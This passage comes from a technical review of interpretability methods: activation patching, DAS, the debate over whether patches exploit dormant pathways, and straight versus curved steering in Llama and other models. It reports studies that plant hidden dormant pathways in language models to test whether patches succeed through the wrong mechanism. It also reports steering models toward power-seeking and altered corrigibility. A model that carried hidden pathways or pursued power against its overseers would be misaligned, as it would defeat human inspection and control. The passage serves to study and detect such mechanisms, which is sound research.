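$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

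Grant and colleagues added this term to Boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model. With a small weight on the term, the patched activations moved closer to natural ones and interchange intervention accuracy didn't fall.

They also tested a version of the CL loss that applies only to the swapped subspaces and replaces the usual DAS objective. The data were artificial 18-dimensional activations, with ten classes on a two-by-five grid and 16 dimensions of noise. Compared with ordinary DAS, the CL loss reduced the earth mover's distance along the two meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was 99.7% with DAS and 99.9% with the CL loss. The benefit was clearer when they trained the alignment map on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 trained maps, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each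 0.1 increase in distance ($R^2 = 0.73$).

The CL loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Its target is also an average of activations, so if those activations lie around a curve, the target itself can be off-manifold. Interventions that follow the curve are designed to avoid this problem.

### The dormant-pathway illusion

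*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a linear patch can create the mechanism it seems to find. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

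With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, patching along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two numbers changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Swapping the third number would give the same output, but the patch leaves that number unchanged. The disconnected first number differs between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the dormant second number, which affects the output. The false positive from the idle gender neuron in *Parasite Features* arises in a similar way.

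Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then gives milk to someone. The model should complete this sentence with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and seemed to play no significant part in the task. Its 3,072 hidden neurons pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so changing their activations along at least 2,304 dimensions has no effect on the rest of the model.

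They used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, and how often the patch flipped the answer, on names and templates that weren't used in training. Removing more than 100% of the preference means the patch reversed it on average.

| Patched part | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
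|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Visible part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Visible part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, one direction had a large effect although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared without the invisible part of the direction. In the residual stream, it mostly remained. (No direction there is invisible to every later component, so "visible" means visible to three heads known to select the name.)

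DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect in an MLP with random weights. Such directions therefore seem to depend on an MLP's position in the model rather than on what it has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect them in most MLP layers between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel, and the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it implausible that signals would cancel almost exactly in every such layer. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every update at a token position has to pass through, and checking the result with evidence beyond its effect on the output.

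### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disputed both the label and the evidence. They first applied the visibility test to the correct direction in the copying network, the third hidden number. Part of this direction is invisible too. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so the test rejects the correct direction. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of the effect.

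The objection depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace that the visible part spans, which amounts to rescaling the vector to length 1, so both directions keep their full effect. With or without this rescaling, the test can't identify the correct direction in this network, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's visible part has 768 dimensions.

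Wu and colleagues argue more generally that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so an accurate description of a variable can include such directions. They also note that the copying network computes something like $x - x + x$, so there are two ways to describe how it copies the input. If we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, the "illusory" direction seems to carry the signal in the ordinary way. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the copying network, but reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, which seem to have different functions.

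The reply by Wu and colleagues is strongest on the experiments. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the name prompts right, and patching along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. The other measure, the share of the model's preference for the right name that a patch removes, can be high even when the output barely changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the preference, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components usually contribute to an answer, so three patches of this size could together flip it.

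Makelov and colleagues had also used DAS to change facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often flipped the answer, and again relied on the invisible part. But Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction then only has to mean "return this answer". In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, co-authored both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

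These experiments show that a patch can activate a dormant pathway in a real model, but not that such a patch can also score well on new examples. A researcher who relied on interchange intervention accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction.

### Planting the pathways

Nobody knows in advance which dormant pathways a language model contains, so it's hard to check whether a successful patch used one. Liu and Chen solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026) by planting dormant pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

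Each planted unit takes a weighted sum of the input to a later MLP and activates only above a threshold. They set the threshold higher than any value that occurred on the benchmark prompts, so the pathways don't affect the model's ordinary answers. The units act on the output in one of four ways:

- New units are silent on ordinary prompts and push directly towards an answer.
- A hijacked neuron is an existing neuron that receives extra input.
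- A distributed pathway spreads extra input over 64 existing neurons.
- An in-range pathway spreads it over 128 neurons and clips each one to its ordinary range, so only the combination is unusual.

The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream, including whole-activation swaps, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. After each one, they switched off the planted pathways. If a successful patch then gave a different answer, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. They made many patches stronger than usual, so the number of these successes isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice.

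When Liu and Chen trained DAS on GPT-2 with any of the first three types of planted pathway in place, it succeeded on 87 to 91% of new gender examples, and the pathways accounted for most of the decision in at least 90% of those successes. The earlier dispute lacked such a case, where a learned linear direction scores well on new examples for the wrong reason. The result also shows that patching the residual stream isn't always safe, because dormant units in later layers can still respond to the patch.

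How often DAS relied on these pathways depended on how strong the model's own signal was. On the agreement task, where GPT-2's signal was strong, DAS relied on them in at most about 7% of its successes, compared with 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Distance at the patch and a test further downstream

In Liu and Chen's tests, a patched activation's distance from natural ones did not reliably distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They measured how far each patched activation lay from the nearest natural activation and from a flat approximation of its 30 nearest neighbours (local PCA), then calculated each measure's AUC for telling the two kinds of success apart. On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than guessing. On the agreement task, neither exceeded 0.62.

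Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes usually lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking shift, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Two other, more elaborate measures, including one that Grant and colleagues proposed, gave inconsistent results.

Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity after the patch:

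1. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token on ordinary prompts, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Apply the patch and note the answer.
3. Run the patched model again, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

If $D$ is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers after the patch, and $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is the same difference with the neurons held in range, then

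$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |D| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}.$$

For example, if the patch gives a difference of 5, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical difference is 4, HPC is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. This means the unusual activity accounts for as much preference as an ordinary prompt produces. A change that has no effect on later layers has an HPC of zero.

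Liu and Chen also tried a version that first projects each later activation onto a flat approximation of its natural neighbours. This can catch unusual combinations of neurons. The table shows the range of AUCs across the four models and two tasks.

| Planted pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | HPC | HPC with local projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
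| One hijacked neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Spread over 64 neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range, 128 neurons | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The good results for the first three types are partly due to the test's design. For new silent units, holding the neurons in range is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. In-range pathways are a fairer test, and HPC often fails on them. Projection helped in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.85, but it performed at about chance on gender in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48) and little better in GPT-2 (0.57).

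Keeping later activity natural can also improve the search. Liu and Chen tested this on the gender task in GPT-2 by adding a penalty to DAS for moving later MLP activations out of their natural region. For the three more visible types of planted pathway, the share of successes that depended mostly on the pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty can steer the search towards the natural mechanism only if the search can reach it. When they barred DAS from the main directions that hold the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

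### Models without planted pathways

Successful patches rarely showed this problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. HPC exceeded 1 in at most 0.8% of successes with whole-activation swaps, mean-difference patches and DAS. Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the direction of greatest variation and the direction it originally found. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The real signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues' view of distributed representations suggests.

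Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. The same restricted search had an HPC above 1 in 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender, all at the last token. These may be natural examples of success through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen can't confirm this without a known pathway to switch off, and later layers may also react to the clamping itself.

The low rates in the other models suggest only that pathways that drive individual neurons out of range are uncommon there. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three pathway types, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses pathways that run through attention or other positions.

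### Off-manifold patches that hide a real variable

The errors so far are false positives, but an off-manifold patch can also make a search miss a variable that the network uses. Grant and colleagues' four-number network contains an example, although they don't present it as one. The average of its two class-A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three units at zero. Patching in this average therefore fails to produce the answer "A", although the network classifies both original activations correctly. Similarly, the coordinate swap on the three-token onion produced a state that matched no list.

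In Grant and colleagues' study, maps that caused more divergence had lower accuracy on new classes. This is the study's closest experimental evidence, but it is a correlation in artificial data, so it doesn't prove that the divergence caused the failures. They did demonstrate the false positive directly, in their hand-built network.

Makelov and colleagues' main results also concern false positives, subject to the reservations that Wu and colleagues raised. Makelov and colleagues do mention a source of false negatives from earlier research. When a patch changes the activation, normally inactive backup components can take over and hide the effect of a variable that the network uses.

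Liu and Chen set out to measure false positives and demonstrated them in pretrained models, but some of their results also suggest false negatives. On the gender task in GPT-2, a DAS direction learned from the unmodified model succeeded 70% of the time in models with in-range pathways, and those pathways contributed little to the successes. The same method succeeded only 39 to 47% of the time in models with the other three types of pathway. Some planted units push towards the wrong answer, so they probably spoiled patches that would otherwise have worked. The gap was smaller in Pythia-1.4B, and the two largest models showed no clear gap on this task. Many of these patches were also stronger than a normal swap.

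None of these studies established a false negative in an unmodified language model. Distance from natural activations may still be more useful for judging failed patches than successful ones. When Liu and Chen included failures and used nearest-neighbour distance to identify decisions that depended mostly on a planted pathway, the AUC rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. If a linear swap fails and its activations lie far from natural ones, the patch itself may have caused the failure.

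## Comparing straight and curved interventions on the same model

A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve, so ordinary inputs may never produce an activation halfway along the line. In 2026 several groups tested whether a model behaves more normally when an intervention follows the curve instead. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, where they steered the same model between the same pairs of values along both routes.

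### Building the curve

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers worked on the residual stream at the last token after layer 28 of 32, shortly before the model gives its answer. Their method, manifold steering, has six steps:

1. Run the model on all the questions of one type (49 for weekdays) and record the activations.
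2. Use PCA to reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64.
3. Average the activations of all questions that have the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
4. Fit a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through these averages in order. For weekdays and months, the two ends join.
5. Give each point on the curve a coordinate $u$. For weekdays and months, $u$ is the angle around the ring in the first two principal components. For letters and ages, it is the position in the sequence.
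6. Move $u$ from the start value to the end value in 50 equal steps, convert each step back into an activation, put it into a run, and record the output.

The two kinds of path are

$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big),$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the average activations for the start and end values, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their coordinates, and $s$ turns a coordinate into a point on the curve. Both formulas interpolate evenly. The first does so between activations, and the second between coordinates.

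### Halfway along a chord and an arc

On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre. The midpoint of the arc is (0.71, 0.71), which is on the circle. The gap between the two midpoints grows with the distance travelled. On an ideal weekday ring, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre.

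The midpoints of the straight and curved paths lie in the same direction, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If each day's logit depends on how far the activation extends in that day's direction, the model's output along the straight path still passes through Tuesday and then Wednesday, but with much less confidence.

In Llama, by contrast, probability on the straight path jumped directly between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Extra dimensions explain this, but a flat ring doesn't. In the extreme case, each day has its own perpendicular axis, so the activation halfway from Monday to Thursday is half Monday and half Thursday, with no component along the axes for Tuesday and Wednesday. The weekday averages at layer 28 are probably somewhere between a flat ring and this extreme.

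### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary answers. They averaged the output probabilities for each correct answer. Each average had one entry per day (or month, letter or age) and one for all other tokens. They then took square roots, which makes Euclidean distance a sensible measure of the difference between two distributions, and fitted a spline through the results.

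If $p(t)$ is the output at step $t$ of a path and $\mathcal{M}_y$ is the curve of ordinary outputs, the score is

$$E = \int_0^1 \min_{q\,\in\,\mathcal{M}_y}\Big(-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Big)\,dt,$$

which they computed as a sum over the 50 steps. A lower score means more natural outputs. They also checked, without any intervention, whether distances between activations matched distances along the output curve.

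| Task | Score, curved path | Score, straight path | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curved path scored 2.6 to 3 times better on every task, but the absolute differences vary much more. The sum inside the logarithm measures the overlap between two distributions, and is 1 when they are identical. On weekdays, the straight path's score of 0.93 over 50 steps corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the curved path, so even the straight path stayed fairly close to ordinary outputs by this measure. On ages, the difference was substantial, with an overlap of about 0.76 for the straight path and 0.90 for the curved one.

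Part of the curved path's success follows from how the researchers built it. The spline passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path from Monday to Thursday will produce those days in order as long as each average produces its own day. This would be true even if the seven days lay on perpendicular axes and only the researchers' spline connected them. The stretches between the averages are more informative. A good control would be a chain of short straight lines through the same averages, which would visit the same days without assuming a smooth curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* used such chains to steer the same model at layer 19.

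The late layer is a second concern. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the concept. But only a few layers then separate the activation from the output, so similar shapes in the two places are less surprising, and a smooth output may largely reflect blending between two nearly finished answers. (Gupta and colleagues saw step-like responses when they moved along the weekday ring at layer 2.)

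### Whether the curvature makes the difference

The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Straight steering overwrote the entire activation with a point on the line, while manifold steering overwrote only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Differences in their scores could therefore reflect the size of the edit as well as the shape of the path.

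In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) used the instruction-tuned version of the same model and confined both methods to 64 components. They also tested a learned path that doesn't need a label for each prompt. To find it, they trained a neural network to re-encode activations so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's outputs, then searched for the shortest path under this distance. The table gives the naturalness score, which isn't directly comparable between the two studies.

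| Path | Replaces | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 64 components | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
| Spline | 64 components | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| Learned | Whole activation | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |

With edits of the same size, the spline's large advantage disappeared. The spline did slightly better than the straight path on weekdays and letters and slightly worse on months and ages. But the weekday edits hardly worked. A weekday was the model's top prediction at only 4% of the steps on the straight path and 5% on the spline, and the target day had a probability of 0.05 at the end of either path. Two interventions that barely change the answer will get similar scores, so this result doesn't show that curvature is irrelevant. The difference between the studies may come from the model, the prompts or the size of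 the edit.

The learned path did much better on weekdays and months but worse on letters and ages. It also ended with more probability on the target in every task, for example 0.79 instead of 0.14 on ages. The shape of the path can't explain this higher final probability, because the search fixes both endpoints and a straight path that replaced the whole activation would end at the same point. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven and list straight and spline paths through the full space as a follow-up. When they trained similar encoders on only the 64 components, steering on weekdays and months was no better than steering along a straight line.

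They also calculated the distance between outputs exactly for weekdays, by differentiating through the layers after the intervention. The resulting paths differed from the learned ones by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, so the network is a good substitute for the exact calculation, at least for weekdays. But the paths would also agree this closely if both stayed near the straight line, which is another reason to run the missing control.

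On ages, the learned path passed through only 14% of the intermediate values, compared with 95% for the spline. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the encoder's geometry differs from the model's when there are many possible answers. A simpler explanation may be that, if the model is nearly certain at both ends, blending "36" directly into "91" is a shorter route in terms of output than going through all the ages in between. A shortest path will follow the sequence only if neighbouring answers overlap enough, or if something else keeps it on the curve.

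### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran their test in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of ordinary outputs, such as Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. Starting from a straight line, they adjusted ten control points in the first 32 principal components until the model's outputs matched 20 targets along the chosen path. They compared the result, which they call a pullback path, with the curve they had fitted to the activations, using an $R^2$ where 1 means that every point lies on the curve.

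| Task | Pullback path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is better evidence than the forward test in one respect, because the search doesn't use the activation curve. But the targets come from the same labelled answers in the same order, so the evidence isn't fully independent.

Two details weaken the result. The $R^2$ counts only the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so the pullback path could wander in other directions without lowering its score. On months, letters and ages, the researchers also penalized paths whose activations strayed in length (distance from the origin) from those at the two ends, to stop the search from taking a shortcut through unusually long activations. Such shortcuts show that natural outputs don't guarantee natural activations. The penalty also discourages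 paths through the middle of a ring, which makes an arc more likely, although weekdays reached an $R^2$ of 0.77 without it.

### A grid of words and a car in a valley

The curves so far have one coordinate. To test a representation with two, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama a random walk over a 5-by-5 grid, with an unrelated noun such as "film" or "rain" at each position. After enough steps, the model predicts words next to the current one on the grid, a layout it can only have learned from the prompt. They fitted a smooth surface through the 25 average activations, using the grid positions as coordinates.

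Moving along one coordinate shifted the predictions across the grid in order while hardly changing the other coordinate. Along straight paths, the predictions jumped between the endpoints. A 9-by-9 cylinder gave similar results. Distances along the surface correlated with distances between outputs at 0.99 for both shapes, compared with 0.90 (grid) and 0.81 (cylinder) for straight-line distances. Text statistics from training can't have arranged these particular words in a grid, so the result extends beyond familiar sequences such as the weekdays.

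Another experiment used a small recurrent network trained to predict video frames of a car that has to climb out of a valley. Its image encoder represented the car's position as a point on a curve in a 64-dimensional space. When the activation moved along that curve, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly uphill. On a straight path between activations, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination.

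The frames are more persuasive than the accompanying correlations, which are 0.996 for distances along the curve and 0.06 for straight-line distances. The "output" here is a probability for each position that the researchers calculated from the activation's distance to the average activation for that position, so comparing it with the activation curve is close to comparing the curve with itself. The same problem affects the reverse test in this model, where the pullback paths ended up almost as close to the curve as points on the fitted path.

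### Changing the mean without changing the spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of an unwanted side effect. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The researchers could then read the mean and standard deviation from the model's output.

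The goal was to move the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Straight steering moved the activation halfway towards the average activation for a mean of 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the predictions became far more spread out. If the model had blended the two predictions equally, half around 300 and half around 700, the standard deviation would have been about 224. Steering along a spline through the average activations for means of 300, 350 and so on up to 700 kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

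This intervention was also at the last layer, and the spline passed through an average activation for a mean of 500. But straight steering did change the model's predicted spread, which the researchers wanted to leave alone. Whether that counts as moving "off the manifold" depends on which manifold is meant. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from around 300 to around 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, while its predicted spread rose and took about 300 tokens to settle. A wide prediction is therefore a normal response to a sudden change.

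Sarfati and colleagues then tested whether the effects of the two variables add. They fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, and predicted the activation for each combination by adding the two displacements. The predictions clearly missed the actual average activations. A linear swap can't be exact if the encoding isn't a sum, so this is some of the best evidence from a pretrained language model for an encoding that could make DAS fail, although the researchers didn't run DAS on it.

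They also trained a linear probe to tell the means apart, with a separate direction for each mean, and steered along a smooth sequence of these directions. This preserved the spread only between 300 and 500. Steering along a single probe direction failed in much the same way as the straight path between averages.

### Curved steering without a known curve

No one has an ordered list of values for traits such as "power-seeking", so *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) uses a general nonlinear method, polynomial kernel PCA. This method describes each activation by its entries and products of those entries, then finds the directions of greatest variation in that larger description. *Curveball Steering* averages two contrasting sets of examples in this space and moves the current activation along the line from one average to the other. Most points on that line don't correspond exactly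 to any activation, so the method estimates one. It then adds back whatever the kernel description left out of the original activation.

The table shows the largest change in behaviour that each method produced. The first four rows give percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and the last four give points out of 100, scored by a language model.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
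|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

Straight steering beat curved steering in four of the eight comparisons on Llama, including rudeness by a wide margin, but only on humour in Phi. It failed so completely on Phi's multiple-choice questions that a poor choice of direction or strength seems as likely an explanation as curvature.

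Raval and colleagues tested straight and curved steering on artificial data whose curvature they controlled. The two methods did about equally well on nearly flat surfaces, but straight steering became much less effective on strongly curved ones. In language models, they found that different clusters of activations needed different steering directions. This explains why one fixed vector has to compromise, but the problem isn't specific to curves, and a separate straight vector for each cluster might also solve it.

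Another approach lets the edit push the activation out of the natural region and then repairs it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations. To steer, they add an ordinary vector, mix the result half and half with random noise, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This pulls the activation back towards those the diffusion model was trained on. They hope the intended change is large enough to survive the noise, but that small abnormalities are lost.

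In Llama 8B, repairing activations with the diffusion model gave more fluent text for the same strength of the intended concept, both when steering with dictionary features and when eliciting personas. But the diffusion model handles one token's activation at a time, without access to the rest of the prompt, so it can make an activation look normal in general without making it fit the text. Its samples were also further from real activations (5.93 on a standard measure of distance between distributions) than two samples of real activations were from each other (2.60).

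These methods differ greatly in what they need beforehand:

| Method | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|
| Spline through averages | A label for every example, the order of the values, and whether the ends join |
| Learned output distances | A list of the possible answers and about 1,000 prompts per task |
| Kernel steering | Two contrasting sets of examples (8,000 to 10,000 conversations per behaviour in this study) |
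| Diffusion repair | A steering vector and a billion activations from the layer |

Some weaknesses of straight steering have simpler remedies than a curved path. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) kept the direction from English to Chinese fixed but chose the strength separately for each input, so that the activation landed in a natural basin instead of stopping short or overshooting. This worked better than using the best single strength for every input, especially on tokens unlike those used for tuning.

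Keeping an activation's length while turning it is another option. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that, for four concepts in seven language models, probes worked almost as well when every activation had the same length, while probes that saw only the length were near chance. Direction therefore carried most of the information. Even so, the paper concludes that steering with a strictly fixed length isn't adequate either. (The result doesn't rule out onion representations, which survive rescaling.)

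### Steering a known curve and finding an unknown variable

Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can align almost any algorithm with almost any network. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that manifolds could help with this problem. Accepting only coordinates on curves fitted to natural activations rules out many artificial solutions.

This restriction should help, but the researcher can still influence the result by choosing the order in which a spline connects the average activations for each label. Suppose we arranged the weekdays alphabetically. A smooth closed curve would pass through the same seven averages, and moving along it would produce the days in alphabetical order. If we also fitted the output curve in that order, the path would probably look natural by the same score. Wurgaft and colleagues can justify the calendar order for weekdays and months because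 it appears in the first two principal components without any labels, but they supplied the order for letters and ages themselves.

A natural-looking path also doesn't show that the model uses the coordinate to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the same model works out months by ordinary addition, and that a reliable ring for the answer appears only several layers later. By layer 28, the ring describes a result that the model has already computed. Steering along it changes the model's upcoming output, which is useful for control but provides little evidence of how the model computed the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their interventions act directly on the output, and leave intermediate variables to future work.

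Their comparison of straight and curved paths also doesn't test whether a linear search would fail. The two paths have corresponding endpoints and differ in the middle, but an interchange intervention moves the variable from the base's value to the source's value without visiting any point in between. If the curve has a subspace to itself, a linear swap already reaches the right endpoint.

### What a curved swap would exchange

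To turn manifold steering into an interchange intervention, we would take the new coordinate from a source run. If $u_b$ and $u_s$ are the coordinates of the points on the curve nearest to the base and source activations, the simplest version is

$$h' = h_b + s(u_s) - s(u_b).$$

DAS adds $P(h_s - h_b)$ to the base activation $h_b$, so its edit depends only on the difference between the source and base activations. The curved intervention uses the position of each activation along the curve. It moves the base to the source's position and preserves the base's offset from the curve.

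But the curve alone doesn't determine what should happen to that deviation. Suppose the curve is a circle of radius 1, the base is (1.2, 0), and we want to change the angle from 0 to 90 degrees. The formula carries the deviation of (0.2, 0) along unchanged and gives (0.2, 1), which has an angle of about 79 degrees and a radius of 1.02. If the network uses the radius, we want (0, 1.2), so the deviation has to turn with the curve. A complete swap therefore needs an invertible map of the whole region, such as polar coordinates.

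With two variables, the map should give each its own coordinate. In the number example, if the base has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 50, and the source has a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100, swapping only the mean should make the model predict numbers around 700 with a standard deviation of 50. The test would be convincing if it worked on combinations of mean and standard deviation that the researcher had left out when fitting the map, and at a layer where the model still had to use the mean.

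The grid experiment comes closest, since it changes one coordinate of a fitted surface while holding the other constant, but the researchers chose the positions instead of reading them from a source run. Wurgaft and colleagues also found a possible second coordinate for weekdays in Llama 3.1 70B. When they grouped questions by the size of the number to add, each group formed its own ring, and the rings stacked into a curved cylinder. Moving around a ring for larger numbers gave the days in order but with less certainty. Swapping the day while keeping the certainty would be a natural test of a curved map, because no linear swap could do this exactly if certainty changes the size of the ring.

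### Nonlinear maps in interchange interventions

Much of the framework for curved swaps already exists. Sutter and colleagues swapped activations through invertible nonlinear maps to show that a high score proves little.

Only one team entered the one public competition on this question. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the two extensions of DAS that the team submitted to the MIB benchmark. One passes the mixed features of base and source through a small neural network, and the other passes them only through tanh, a function that squashes large values. One of the tasks, RAVEL, involves changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

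| Fact about the city | DAS | With tanh | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75% | 84% | 83% |
| Country | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Language | 63% | 72% | 72% |

The team applied the small network only during training, so the swap that the benchmark scores seems to be an ordinary linear one, using a rotation learned in an unusual way. If so, a better linear subspace existed all along and standard DAS training had failed to find it, and these large gains are not evidence that the model stores facts about cities nonlinearly. The simple tanh version did as well as the more flexible one, which also suggests that the benefit came from training and not from fitting a curve.

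Arad and colleagues interpret the result more favourably to nonlinear methods, but they also want further controls to check that a map finds a variable the model uses rather than computing the variable itself. A useful first control would be to start ordinary DAS from the rotation that the tanh version learned. If DAS then kept the higher accuracy, its original lower score was due to a training failure and was not evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

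## A benchmark failure re-examined: the carry digit in two-digit addition

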